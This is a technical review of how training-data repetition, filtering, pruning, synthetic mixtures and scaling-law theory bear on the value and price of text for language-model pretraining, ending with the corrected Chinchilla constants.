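| 4 | 400 | 373 | 0.85 | 0.122 |
| 16 | 1,600 | 1,058 | 0.39 | 0.085 |
| 40 | 4,000 | 1,517 | 0.08 | 0.075 |
| No limit | – | 1,639 | 0 | 0.073 |

With 400 billion fresh tokens the data penalty would be 0.119, so four epochs of repeated text do almost as well as the same amount of fresh text. With 4 trillion fresh tokens the penalty would be 0.053. No number of repeats can bring it that low, because effective data cannot exceed U × (1 + R*), or about 16.4 times the unique text.

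The four-epoch result is a direct measurement, and Muennighoff and colleagues found the same pattern on a second, noisier web collection. The ceiling is much less certain. The formula also discounts parameters beyond what the text can support. When they removed that discount and refitted the same runs, they obtained an R* of 2.9, which lowers the ceiling from 16.4 times the unique text to 3.9 times. In *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) obtained an R* of 7.8 or 14 on new runs, depending on the training settings, and 24 or 39 on the older runs. A valuation that depends on the ceiling could therefore be wrong by a factor of ten.

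### Larger models overfit sooner

With enough repeats, a model starts to memorise its training text and gets worse at predicting other text. The effective-data formula can't represent this overfitting, because in the formula another repeat never reduces D′. Muennighoff and colleagues excluded most runs with rising loss from their fit, reasoning that a developer would stop training before the loss rose.

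Lovelace and colleagues kept such runs. They trained hundreds of models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters on 50 million to 6 billion unique tokens, for up to 16 epochs. Their simplest formula counts every repeated token as fresh and then adds a charge for overfitting:

L = E + A/N^α + B/(U(1 + R))^β + P × R × N/U

The penalty grows with the number of repeats R and with N/U, the number of parameters per unique token. P is the only new constant. This formula explained 95 per cent of the variation in loss among the runs with repeats, compared with 58 per cent for the effective-data formula.

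Under this formula there is a best number of epochs. Loss stops falling when the gain from processing more tokens equals the added overfitting:

βB / (U^β (1 + R)^(β+1)) = P × N/U

Under the fitted constants, a model with 250 million parameters should make about eight passes over 200 million unique tokens, while a model with a billion parameters should make only about three.

P depends heavily on the training settings, especially weight decay, which shrinks the parameters slightly at every update and so makes memorising harder. Raising weight decay from the usual 0.1 to 1.0 cut P by about 70 per cent. P also varies between studies, and was about an eighth as large in the runs of Muennighoff and colleagues as in the new ones, so developers would need to measure it for their own set-up.

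When text is scarce, Muennighoff and colleagues favour spending extra compute on more epochs with a smaller model, while Lovelace and colleagues favour a larger model trained for fewer epochs. Lovelace and colleagues trace the difference to the earlier study's baseline, which took its constants from DeepMind's runs and fitted the study's own single-epoch runs poorly. With the baseline refitted, the earlier formula also recommends larger models. In a test by Lovelace and colleagues with 500 million unique tokens and a fixed compute budget, a model with 2.2 billion parameters trained for three epochs reached a perplexity of 17.7, while the earlier formula's choice of 950 million parameters and seven epochs reached 19.3.

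That is good evidence for small datasets, but it isn't conclusive for large ones. In a test by Muennighoff and colleagues with 25 billion unique tokens, a 6.3-billion-parameter model trained for about ten epochs slightly outperformed an 8.7-billion-parameter model trained for seven. This is a measured result, so refitting the equation doesn't change it.

Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, avoided much of the dependence on fitted formulas. For each model size, they trained models for a single epoch on increasing amounts of text. They then found how much fresh text would have given the same loss as a run with repeated text, and used that to calculate the average value of a repeated token. The models in the main set of runs had 23 million to 361 million parameters and trained on 5 to 300 tokens per parameter for up to 16 epochs.

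A token in the second epoch was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 of a fresh one, which supports the earlier finding that a few repeats are cheap. Beyond that the value fell faster than the older formula predicts. The average repeated token was worth half a fresh one at about

2.7 × (D/N)^0.24 epochs

where D/N is the number of training tokens per parameter, counting repeats. That is between five and six epochs at 20 tokens per parameter and about ten at 300. The formula of Muennighoff and colleagues reaches the same point only after about 25 epochs. Some repeats did outright harm. About a quarter of the runs with repeats that Chai and Xiong could compare with a single pass over the same text ended with a higher loss than the single pass.

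Their measurements also explain some of the conflicting advice. The extra loss from repeating text rather than using fresh text depended almost entirely on R × N/U, which also appears in Lovelace and colleagues' overfitting penalty. In separate runs on the same billion tokens, the best number of epochs fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. When the unique text grew in proportion to the model, the best number of epochs barely changed. A rule such as "four epochs are safe" therefore needs to specify the model size and the amount of unique text.

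The order of the repeats matters too. Models trained several times on one portion of the text before moving on to the next did much worse than models trained with the same repeats spread throughout training.

### Using compute to save text

Kim and colleagues studied the extreme case of a developer with a fixed amount of text and unlimited compute. They limited themselves to 200 million tokens of web text and searched for the lowest loss they could reach. With ordinary settings, extra compute soon stopped helping. Even after they tuned the number of epochs, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

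Two changes removed this limit. The first was much stronger weight decay, about 30 times the usual value for the largest models, which made the loss fall steadily as model size increased. The second was an ensemble, a group of models trained separately on the same text, whose predictions are averaged. The models learn somewhat different patterns because each starts from different random parameters and sees the text in a different order. An ensemble of three 300-million-parameter models reached a lower loss than the estimated limit for a single model of any size.

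The team expressed each gain as the amount of text that the standard recipe would need to match it.

| Recipe | Estimated lowest loss | Data multiplier at that loss | Data multiplier of the best models trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, with tuned epochs | 3.75 | 1 | 1 |
| Strong weight decay | 3.43 | 2.29 | 2.09 |
| Strong weight decay and ensembles | 3.17 | 5.17 | 3.75 |

The third column extrapolates to infinitely large models and ensembles, so the last column is the safer guide. Running an ensemble takes a lot of compute, but a smaller model can keep much of the benefit. The team trained a single 300-million-parameter model on a mixture of the original text and text generated by an ensemble of eight models, and it kept 83 per cent of the ensemble's improvement.

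It is unclear whether the multipliers hold for commercial models. Kim and colleagues repeated the experiment with up to 1.6 billion tokens and found that the data curves for every recipe had nearly the same exponent and floor, which implies that the multipliers stay constant at any scale. But commercial training sets are thousands of times larger. Even if a fivefold gain carried over in full, it would postpone the exhaustion of public text by less than two years at the growth rate of 2.4-fold a year.

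Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, found a smaller gain on top of strong weight decay. Their method, masked-input regularization, has the model predict each next token twice, once from the normal text and once from a copy with some tokens hidden at random. Hiding tokens makes it harder for the model to rely on memorised passages. With 100 million unique tokens, the method lowered the loss of a 1.4-billion-parameter model from 3.347 to 3.317, but it lowered the loss of a 72-million-parameter model by only 0.006. The team estimates that using the method is equivalent to having about 1.3 times as much unique text, but each training step takes more compute. Nobody has shown that this gain adds to the gain from ensembles, so multiplying 5.17 by 1.3 would be premature.

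Xu and colleagues also found that a weak baseline can exaggerate such gains. Earlier studies had reported that diffusion language models, which learn to fill in hidden tokens, beat ordinary models when text is scarce. The team saw the same result with standard weight decay, with a loss of 3.60 for the diffusion model and 3.88 for the ordinary one. With strong weight decay, the diffusion model lost its advantage, with a loss of 3.48 against the ordinary model's 3.42.

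Xu and colleagues also found that the interaction Videau and colleagues measured persists when models reuse their text, with larger models gaining more from added unique text than smaller ones did. They propose a formula for this interaction, SoftQ, which predicted held-out runs better than the Chinchilla equation.

### What reuse does to the price of text

Reuse can make new text less valuable or a scarce corpus more valuable, depending on which text it improves. Suppose a better recipe makes every unique token do the work of m tokens. The data penalty becomes B/(mU)^β, and the gain from one more unique token is

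βB / (m^β × U^(β+1))

The reduction in loss from the next token is smaller than before by a factor of m^β. With the 5.17-fold multiplier and the exponent of about 0.235 that Kim and colleagues fitted, it is about a third smaller. If the price is proportional to this reduction, a buyer with this recipe should offer about a third less for more text of the kind it already has.

The fall can be larger where overfitting is a problem, because new text then helps in two ways. In the simplest formula of Lovelace and colleagues, a billion-parameter model that makes four passes over 200 million tokens gains from one per cent more unique text both through the data term, which lowers its loss by 0.0033, and through reduced overfitting, which lowers it by another 0.0035. Strong weight decay, which only requires changing a training setting, reduces the total gain from 0.0068 to 0.0039, making the new text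 worth over two-fifths less.

These reductions apply only to buyers with compute to spare. Muennighoff and colleagues found that getting the lowest loss from 100 million tokens took about 7,000 times as much compute as a compute-optimal single pass. A developer with only enough compute for one pass can't replace new text with repeats, so the better recipes don't change what it should pay for new text.

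The effect is different when a developer reuses only one scarce corpus and has plenty of other text. Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, trained over 2,000 models with 101 million to 805 million parameters on such mixtures, for example a little German text with a great deal of English. The scarce text could bear 15 to 20 repetitions before its value was used up, far more than when a model repeats everything, because the fresh English text holds back overfitting. Their formula for effective data adds the two sources:

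D_eff = (1 − h) × D_total + τ × D_T

Here h is the share of training devoted to the scarce text, and D_T is the effective amount of that text after repetition, calculated with a formula like that of Muennighoff and colleagues. The constant τ is the value of a scarce token relative to a general one.

A simplified version shows how reuse affects the value of the scarce corpus. If the other text supplies G effective tokens and each of the S scarce tokens counts as m effective tokens, the data penalty is B/(G + mS)^β. Without the corpus it would be B/G^β, so a higher m always increases the value of the corpus as a whole. The value of one more scarce token also rises with m while G exceeds βmS. With β = 0.353, this holds until the scarce corpus supplies about three-quarters of all effective data. For a corpus of 1 billion tokens alongside 100 billion effective tokens of other text, raising m from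 1 to 10 makes each additional scarce token almost nine times as valuable.

G must measure how much the other text helps with the buyer's task. English web pages may barely help a model of German case law, in which case G is small and further German text loses value sooner. Sedova and colleagues also measured loss only on the scarce kind of text, so their results support a higher price from a buyer who wants a model to do well on it.

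Kim and colleagues continued training an existing 3-billion-parameter model on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text, using smaller batches, repeated passes and an ensemble of eight models. The ensemble scored 40.6 per cent on three mathematics tests, compared with 39.2 per cent for a single model trained with the original settings on the full 73 billion tokens. The team counts this as a 17.5-fold gain in data efficiency, but that overstates the effect of reuse. Smaller batches alone accounted for almost four of the ten points gained on the 4 billion tokens, and the 73-billion-token run did not use them. Still, a developer with this recipe would have good reason to pay more for the first 4 billion tokens and much less for the other 69 billion. The owner of a small collection benefits only if the collection has no close substitute, because a buyer who needs 4 billion tokens instead of 73 billion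 can also choose among more sellers.

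## Experiments that change which text is used

The scaling laws described so far measure data by the number of tokens, as if all tokens were equally useful. But developers discard most of the web text they collect, and some have a language model rewrite part of what remains. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) reports that DCLM-Baseline, a well-known public dataset, keeps only about 1 per cent of the web text it came from. Several teams have measured the value of such choices by changing the text and keeping the rest of the training recipe fixed. The value depends on the size of the training run and on the tasks in the test.

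### Cleaning and the constants of the curve

Ardalani, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs*, made 23 versions of a web corpus and fitted a separate scaling law to each. The collection, called QualityPajama, starts from about 3 trillion tokens of English pages in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Fourteen versions were filtered, for example to remove offensive pages, boilerplate or duplicates. The other nine contain text that a language model rewrote. The team trained more than 2,000 models, with 100 million to 8 billion parameters, on up to 200 billion tokens. They tested all the models on the same texts from outside the corpus to make the losses comparable.

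The fits used the Chinchilla equation, in which the data penalty is B/D^β. Cleaning changed all five constants in the equation. It would have changed only B if its sole effect were to make each token as useful as several uncleaned ones. Across 12 of the filtered datasets, the data exponent β ranged from 0.18 to 0.25. At the compute budget of Llama 3.1 405B, a large Meta model, the best ratio of tokens to parameters differed by a factor of up to 182. Some of the curves also crossed, so the best filter in a small run may not be the best in a large one.

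Whether a given filter raises or lowers the exponent is less clear. In one set of fits, removing exact duplicates lowered B from 442 to 157, which reduces the loss, and lowered β from 0.171 to 0.156, which slows later improvement. The change in B matters far more at these values, because the deduplicated data would have the smaller data penalty up to about 10^30 tokens. But in another set of fits in the same paper, removing duplicates raised β from 0.195 to 0.209. B and β also had a rank correlation of 0.96 across the filters. Real differences between datasets could explain this correlation, but so could fitting errors that offset each other.

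The team itself found that the standard fit put the irreducible loss near zero, which is implausible, in 59 per cent of 299 pairings of training and test text. A more stable method gave the same broad trends, so the shifts in the exponent are probably real. They are evidence against Liu and Gore's claim that the choice of text leaves the exponent unchanged, but the individual exponents are too uncertain to disprove it.

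The estimated savings from removing duplicates are also uncertain. Exact deduplication removed 17 per cent of the text, and the team projects that it cut the compute needed to reach a given loss by a factor of 100. The team projects a further factor of 10 from removing near-duplicates as well, but a total of only 300 compared with no deduplication. The first two factors multiply to 1,000, so the three figures can't all describe the same point on the curves, and all three are extrapolations. Deduplication is clearly worth doing, but this evidence doesn't justify paying a hundred times more for deduplicated text.

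### Better text against better models

An experiment published in September 2026 compared progress in data with progress in model design. The researchers took one public model recipe and one public corpus for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained the combinations with compute budgets of up to 10^19 operations. The recipes ran from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, and the corpora from OpenWebText, with about 9 billion tokens, to the much larger and more heavily filtered UltraFineWeb. Because losses on different corpora aren't comparable, the researchers scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions.

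At the largest budget, moving from the 2019 corpus to the 2025 one was equivalent to using 12.0 times the compute, and moving from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 one was equivalent to using 3.7 times. Adding a data effect and a model effect explained 88 per cent of the variation in scores, which the researchers read as a sign that the two kinds of progress are mostly independent. The compute figures fit that reading less well. Independent gains would multiply to about 44 times, but the newest recipe and corpus together improved efficiency by 1.57 times a year, or only about 15 times over the six years.

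The ratio of 12.0 to 3.7 may not hold for commercial models, because the experiments' budgets were tens of millions of times smaller than those of the largest pretraining runs. Small models have little spare capacity, so poor text harms them more. Many advances in model design also help keep very large runs stable, and that benefit doesn't show up in small runs. The results also depend on the choice of benchmarks. The Pile, a 2020 corpus with many scientific papers, legal opinions and computer programs, did worse than OpenWebText, probably because the benchmarks rarely test knowledge of that material.

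Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also suggests that most software progress might come from better data, but warns that different assumptions could change some estimates almost tenfold. Gundlach and colleagues' loss-based estimate left a large part of progress unexplained, and some readers attributed that part to data. In *I don’t think it helps support the idea that it’s data*, a member of the team objects that they never claimed this and that their estimate doesn't cover performance on tasks.

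Training data can raise a model's benchmark score because it resembles the benchmark. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a method that deliberately selects such data. It ranks web documents by their similarity to practice questions from chosen benchmarks and, by default, keeps the top tenth. Over compute budgets from 10^19 to 10^22 operations, models trained on the selected text needed about a fifth of the compute to match models trained on unfiltered text. On one pool of text, the saving ranged from a factor of 1.8 on WinoGrande, a test of common sense, to 10.4 on a set of easy science questions.

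Text that the method chose for ten standard benchmarks gave the best scores on those ten, but a lower average than DCLM-Baseline on 39 others (44.2 against 46.3). Selecting text that resembled code from GitHub gave lower scores on the ten benchmarks than no selection. A seller's claim of "high-quality data" is therefore of little use to a buyer who has not named a task.

### When discarded text becomes useful

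Filtering raises the average quality of the text but leaves less of it, and having less text matters more as compute grows. In the benchmark-matching runs, the best share of text to keep was 3 per cent at 10^20 operations and was projected to be 30 per cent at 10^23.

Mohri and colleagues tested the extreme case of no filter. They drew 670 million tokens at random from Common Crawl and made five filtered versions, which kept between 2 and 50 per cent of the text. They trained models of several sizes on the unfiltered text and on each filtered version, until further passes stopped helping or they reached their compute limit. A 15-million-parameter model did better on most of the filtered versions than on the unfiltered text, however long it trained. Models with 330 million parameters or more eventually did better on the unfiltered text than on any of the filtered versions. The test texts were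 cleaned or synthetic, so the choice of test did not favour the unfiltered text.

Even documents with their words in random order helped. After about 11 billion training tokens, a 330-million-parameter model performed better with most amounts of added shuffled text than with none. Shuffled text still shows which words occur together, and a large model can apparently learn from that without becoming worse at normal sentences. Mohri and colleagues expect false statements to be more harmful, since a model trained often on the claim that Copenhagen is the capital of France will learn it. In a small check, web pages that supported the answers to exam questions outnumbered pages that contradicted them by at least ten to one.

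Filtering is still worthwhile at current compute budgets. For a billion-parameter model, unfiltered text gave better results than filtered text after about one pass over the 670-million-token pool, but only after about ten passes over a pool of 10 billion tokens. Mohri and colleagues extrapolate that training on all 240 trillion tokens of their Common Crawl collection would beat training on the output of one standard filter at about 10^30 operations, roughly 2,000 times their estimate for the largest pretraining runs. This is a long extrapolation from pools of at most 10 billion tokens, but the direction is consistent across their experiments. The same page can have negative value to a developer with a small model and positive value to one with a large model and plenty of compute.

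Many developers compromise by using their best text more often than the rest. *InfoLaw* (2026) reports that ordinary scaling laws work well when no text is repeated but are seriously limited when training mixes text of different quality and repeats some of it.

### Why well-chosen examples can beat a power law

Filters remove whole classes of text, while pruning ranks individual examples and keeps only the most useful for training. *Beyond neural scaling laws* (Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues, 2022) showed that pruning can in theory make error fall faster than any power law.

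For example, suppose a model has to find the point between 0 and 1 that separates two classes. After 1,000 random labelled examples, the closest ones on either side of the point leave a gap of about 0.002. Only about one in 500 further random examples will fall inside the gap, and the rest don't narrow it, so the error shrinks only in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of examples. An example in the middle of the gap would halve it. Starting from the whole interval, twenty examples, each in the middle of the remaining gap, would narrow it to about one millionth.

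Sorscher and colleagues mathematically analysed a perceptron, a linear classifier with many inputs, trained on only the hardest examples, which lie closest to the boundary between the classes. The error eventually returns to a power law if the share of examples kept is constant, but it can fall exponentially with the number kept if that share shrinks as the collection grows. Keeping easy examples works better when there is little data to start from, because they show roughly where the boundary is.

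The exponential gain applies only to the examples used in training, however. A developer who can't make examples to order has to search through roughly a million random ones to find one within a millionth of the boundary. Pruning therefore saves compute but still requires a large collection to choose from.

Dohmatob (2026), in *Hard Way, The Only Way*, derives a related result for a linear classifier with N inputs, trained with squared-error loss. The error falls as P^(−1/2) when the classifier is trained on all P examples in a collection, and as P^(−1) when it is trained on only the 2N hardest. With this selection, making the collection 100 times larger cuts the error by a factor of 100 instead of 10. The result assumes normally distributed inputs and a perfect measure of difficulty.

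In practice, Sorscher and colleagues beat power-law scaling with image classifiers, although most of the ten difficulty measures they tried worked poorly on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The results for language models are more modest. *Critical Data Size of Language Models from a Grokking Perspective* (2024) cites a 2023 experiment by Marion and colleagues, who ranked the text in a pretraining dataset by how well an existing model could predict it, then cut the dataset by up to 70 per cent and kept most of its benefit. This is a useful but one-off reduction in data, and it doesn't establish a new scaling law.

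Small curated datasets have worked best when used after pretraining. *Why Less is More (Sometimes)* (2025) cites LIMO and s1, two methods that used such datasets to improve mathematical reasoning, and offers a theory of when a subset beats the full data. Pretrained models have already learned from a huge amount of text, so these results provide little evidence about how much text a model needs in total.

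### The value of one example

A researcher can estimate the value of a single example by training one model with it and another without it, then comparing their losses. The difference is the example's marginal contribution. The leave-one-out method measures this contribution by removing the example from the full dataset. The method works badly with duplicates. If a dataset contains two copies of a valuable document, removing either one barely changes the loss, so both get a value near zero.

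Data Shapley, which borrows a rule from game theory for dividing joint gains, averages the marginal contribution over datasets of every size. For a dataset of n examples, the value of example z is

φ(z) = (1/n) × [ψ_0(z) + ψ_1(z) + … + ψ_(n−1)(z)]

where ψ_k(z) is the average reduction in loss when z joins k randomly chosen other examples. Two copies of a document now share its value, because in many of the smaller datasets only one of them is present.

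Covert, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for the Value of Individual Data Points in Machine Learning*, found that this contribution follows its own power law:

ψ_k(z) ≈ c(z) / k^α(z)

Both c and α differ between examples (this α is unrelated to the model-size exponent). The team measured 1,000 film reviews in datasets of 100 to 1,000 reviews, averaging 1,000 measurements at each of ten sizes. The formula explained about 98 per cent of the variation, and between 93 and 99 per cent across three datasets and three types of simple model. Most exponents were between 1 and 1.5, which is compatible with the 1.28 that the Chinchilla equation implies for the average token.

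Differences in α can change the ranking of examples. Suppose one review has c = 1 and α = 1.5, and another has c = 0.1 and α = 1. The first is worth about three times as much as the second in a dataset of 10 reviews, the same in a dataset of 100, and about a third as much in a dataset of 1,000. A buyer can't assume that examples that helped a small model will also help once the dataset has grown.

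The law also implies that Shapley values can greatly overstate what a buyer with a large dataset gains from one more example. With a million examples and an exponent of 1.28, nearly 90 per cent of an example's Shapley value comes from what it adds to datasets of 1,000 examples or fewer, if the law holds from the first example onwards. The Shapley value is then about 200 times what the example adds to the full million.

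Wang, Qi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Data Value in the Age of Scaling* that nobody can calculate these values directly for a large language model, because both methods need repeated retraining. Covert and colleagues reduced the number of measurements per example to about 100, but they worked with small classifiers. The per-example law remains untested at pretraining scale.

### Overlap and the order of purchase

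Whole datasets interact too. Bilmes, Bhatt and Das (2026), in *How Much Is a Dataset Worth?*, show that the usual scaling laws belong to a class of value functions called submodular. A function f is submodular if an addition v is worth at least as much to a small collection S as to any larger collection T that contains S:

f(S + v) − f(S) ≥ f(T + v) − f(T)

Submodularity is diminishing returns stated for sets instead of quantities. A scaling law is a very simple case because it depends only on the size of each set. Other submodular functions can also depend on what the set contains.

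In experiments with ImageNet, size alone was a poor predictor of a training set's performance. Each set had equal numbers of images from every class, and some small sets beat much larger ones at every training budget. The best predictor was a score called facility location, which is high when every image in the full collection has a close match in the chosen subset. Random subsets of the same size all performed almost identically. The experiments behind scaling laws draw their subsets at random, so they hardly ever include unusually good or bad ones, which helps to explain why the laws fit so well.

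A hypothetical developer has 10 billion tokens and can buy three more datasets: a newspaper archive of 10 billion tokens, a news aggregator's collection of 10 billion, and 6 billion tokens of court judgments. The archive contains 8 billion of the aggregator's tokens. Nothing else overlaps, and every distinct token is equally useful. A second copy of an article adds no value, since the developer can repeat the first copy without buying it again. The gains below are based on the invented curve from the first section, where each doubling of data removes a fifth of the reducible loss.

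| Order of purchase | Gain from archive | Gain from aggregator | Gain from judgments | Total after two purchases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Archive, aggregator, judgments | 0.095 | 0.012 | 0.028 | 0.107 |
| Archive, judgments, aggregator | 0.095 | 0.008 | 0.031 | 0.126 |
| Aggregator, archive, judgments | 0.012 | 0.095 | 0.028 | 0.107 |
| Judgments, aggregator, archive | 0.008 | 0.059 | 0.067 | 0.126 |

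Either news collection is worth more than the judgments when bought alone, but a developer who can afford only two datasets would do better to buy one news collection and the judgments than both news collections. Once the developer has the archive, the aggregator's text lowers the loss by only 0.012. A scaling law that counted all the aggregator's tokens as new would predict a reduction of 0.047, about four times as large.

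The Shapley value is 0.046 for each news collection and 0.042 for the judgments, so the judgments rank last even though they are the best second purchase. Shapley values divide the total gain among three sellers whose data the buyer already has, so they are more useful for splitting a payment than for choosing what to buy next.

### Mixtures of real and synthetic text

The value of synthetic text, which is text written by a model, depends heavily on what the developer mixes it with. For QualityPajama, Ardalani and colleagues had a 7-billion-parameter model rewrite web pages as clear articles, as questions and answers, or as textbook chapters. They trained new models on web text, on rewritten text, and on mixtures that were one-third or two-thirds rewritten. Mixtures consistently beat either kind alone, and the best proportion of rewritten text changed with scale.

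The table gives an idea of the differences by applying the published constants for the question-and-answer mixtures, first near the upper end of the training runs and then at the size of Llama 3.1 405B.

| Training text | Loss with 3 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens | Loss with 405 billion parameters, 15.6 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Web text only | 3.50 | 1.80 |
| One-third questions and answers | 2.97 | 1.66 |
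| Two-thirds questions and answers | 2.75 | 1.72 |
| Questions and answers only | 2.93 | 1.71 |

The mixture with two-thirds rewritten text is best at the smaller scale, and the mixture with one-third is best at the larger scale. The larger-scale results, in the last column, are extrapolated to about 20,000 times as much compute. The two mixtures differ there mainly in their estimated irreducible loss, the constant the team had the most trouble with. The advantage of mixing at the smaller scale is much better supported. Rewriting also brings in outside information, because the model that did it had learned from a large body of text of its own.

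Rewriting starts from real documents, but a model that generates text more freely tends to favour common knowledge and leave out rare facts. Wang and colleagues model this by ranking pieces of knowledge from common to rare and assuming that the frequency of the i-th piece in real text is proportional to i^−b. Synthetic text covers only the first k ranks. If a share π of the training data is real, the error falls quickly until the dataset reaches roughly k^b examples, levels off until about k^b/π, and then falls again once the dataset contains enough real examples of rare knowledge.

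With k = 1,000 and b = 1.5, for example, the plateau starts at around 32,000 examples. It ends at around 63,000 if half the data is real, and at around 320,000 if a tenth is. These figures leave out constant factors, which the theory doesn't determine. Someone who measured the value of data during the plateau could conclude that more data was nearly worthless and miss the later improvement.

Wang and colleagues observed the three phases on an arithmetic task and in image classification, but have not shown them in large-scale pretraining. If language models behave the same way, cheap synthetic text lowers the value of additional real text about common subjects, while real text about rare subjects remains hard to replace.

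## Theory and re-analysis: how far the curves can be extrapolated

A buyer valuing ten trillion tokens has to extend the curve far beyond the training runs it was fitted to, which for Chinchilla used at most 500 billion tokens. A theory of why loss follows a power law would help, because it could predict the exponent and where the curve should bend. One of the two main theories starts from the number of ways in which passages can differ, and the other from how often the facts and skills needed to predict text occur.

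### Dividing up a manifold

Sharma and Kaplan (2020) proposed the geometric theory in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*. A manifold is a set of points that a few coordinates can describe. The Earth's surface is a two-dimensional manifold in three-dimensional space, since latitude and longitude locate any place on it. In the theory, a network learns to describe each passage by the d coordinates that matter for predicting the next token. It then divides this d-dimensional manifold into small regions and makes a linear approximation in each.

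The exponent depends on how quickly the regions shrink. Covering the manifold takes about s^(−d) regions of side s, so the number of parameters N grows as s^(−d). The error of a linear approximation to a smooth function grows as s^2, and the loss grows as the square of that error, s^4. Substituting s = N^(−1/d) gives a reducible loss proportional to N^(−4/d).

Sharma and Kaplan derived this for model size, but similar reasoning applies to data. D examples scattered over the manifold lie about D^(−1/d) apart, so the data exponent β should also be about 4/d if the model interpolates smoothly between them. In 12 dimensions, β would be about one third. Halving the distance between examples would then take 4,096 (2^12) times as much text and would cut the reducible loss by a factor of 16.

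The theory worked well when small networks learned to imitate a "teacher" network with a known number of inputs. The match is poor for language. The model-size exponent of 0.076 from the 2020 experiments implies a dimension of about 53, but Sharma and Kaplan measured at least 90 inside a GPT-type model. This doesn't contradict the theory, because 4/d is only a lower limit on the exponent, and loss falls faster when a problem splits into simpler parts. But the limit is too loose to be useful for forecasting. The exponent of 0.076 also comes from a formula without a floor, while the theory describes the loss above the floor. Chinchilla's model-size exponent of about 0.35 implies only 11 or 12 dimensions, which is even further from 90.

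The power law should end when the loss nears the entropy of the text (its unavoidable unpredictability) or when the model overfits a limited dataset. The range of model sizes it covers should grow exponentially with d, which would explain why the line stays straight for so long. Sharma and Kaplan suggest that it could also end because the manifold is thin in some directions, like a pancake. A model that divides the manifold into coarse regions can ignore the thin directions, but further progress eventually requires dividing those too. Each improvement would then require a larger increase in model size, which could not be predicted from small runs.

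### Learning common facts before rare ones

The frequency theory needs no geometry. Hutter's model in *Learning Curve Theory* (2021) has a learner that memorises items, some of which are much more common than others. Suppose the k-th most common item turns up with probability proportional to k^(−(a+1)), where a is a positive constant. After D examples, the learner has seen item k about D × k^(−(a+1)) times. If it needs a fixed number of sightings to learn an item, it has learned the first n items, where n grows as D^(1/(a+1)). The items it hasn't learned make up a share of the text proportional to n^(−a), so the reducible loss is proportional to

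D^(−a/(a+1))

The data exponent is a/(a+1), which is always below 1. When a = 0.5, the exponent is one third, so with eight times as much text the learner learns four times as many items and its reducible loss halves. Simulations with a = 1 and a = 0.1 gave exponents close to the predicted 0.5 and 0.091.

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, extended the idea from memorised items to "quanta", indivisible skills or pieces of knowledge. They trained small networks on a mixture of 500 puzzles whose frequencies followed a power law with a = 0.4. The networks learned each puzzle fairly suddenly, usually the common ones first, yet the average loss fell smoothly and roughly as predicted. The pattern was less clear in real language models. Some tokens became predictable all at once as model size increased, but most improved at several different sizes,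 so predicting a single token seems to draw on several skills.

According to *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026), research on debugging, assembly and repair work had already produced the same formula independently. The match is weak evidence about language models, because any learner that picks up common things before rare ones would produce such a curve.

In this theory, loss departs from the power law when the supply of rare items changes. If a text source leaves out rare items, a model eventually learns nothing new from more of its text, much like the plateau that Wang and colleagues predict for synthetic text. If the number of useful items is finite and the model has learned nearly all of them, loss should fall faster than a power law.

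*Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) combines the two theories. In its model, either the geometry or the frequencies can be the bottleneck, and the smaller of the two exponents determines the overall rate. However, *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) finds that the frequency formula holds for classification but not for predicting the next token. In its model of language, where small pieces are nested in larger ones, rare features change only the final loss, so they would affect the floor E but not β.

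The most direct test of a theory is to predict the exponent from the text before training anything. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) did this by measuring how quickly the correlation between two tokens weakens with distance and how quickly the next token becomes less uncertain as the context gets longer. Weak correlations take more text to detect, so a model trained on more text can use longer contexts. The predictions, which have no adjustable constants, closely matched training runs on TinyStories, a set of simple stories, and WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles. This is better evidence than a curve fitted afterwards, but both datasets are tiny by commercial standards. If the theory is right, the exponent is a property of the text, so a buyer can't assume Liu and Gore's universal value of one third.

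### What was wrong with the Chinchilla fit

Because there is no settled theory, most long extrapolations rely on fitted constants, and the published Chinchilla constants were wrong. *Chinchilla Scaling*, a re-analysis by Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI, reconstructed the data from a chart in the original paper. Each point's position gave the model size and compute, and its colour gave the loss to within about 0.01. The team recovered 245 runs and fitted the same equation to 240 of them.

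In the original fit, Hoffmann and colleagues averaged the errors over all runs instead of summing them, which made the values so small that the fitting program stopped before reaching the best answer. One of the lead authors later confirmed this. The paper also rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which overstates the data penalty by about 13 per cent at 100 billion tokens. Rounding caused most of the visible misfit, but the unrounded constants still fitted significantly worse than the new ones.

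| Constant | Published, unrounded | Corrected | Standard error of corrected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.6934 | 1.8172 | 0.03 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.01 | 124.58 |
| α | 0.3392 | 0.3478 | 0.02 |
| B | 410.7 | 2085.43 | 1293.23 |
| β | 0.2849 | 0.3658 | 0.02 |

The early stop also made the published intervals far too narrow. Hoffmann and colleagues put the exponent of the best model size between 0.454 and 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues calculate that such precision would require about 600,000 training runs, while Hoffmann's team probably had fewer than 500.

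When the training text grows from 1 trillion to 10 trillion tokens, the data penalty, B/D^β, falls by the following amounts under the three sets of constants:

- Published, rounded: 410.7/(10^12)^0.28 − 410.7/(10^13)^0.28 = 0.179 − 0.094 = 0.085
- Published, unrounded: 410.7/(10^12)^0.2849 − 410.7/(10^13)^0.2849 = 0.157 − 0.081 = 0.075
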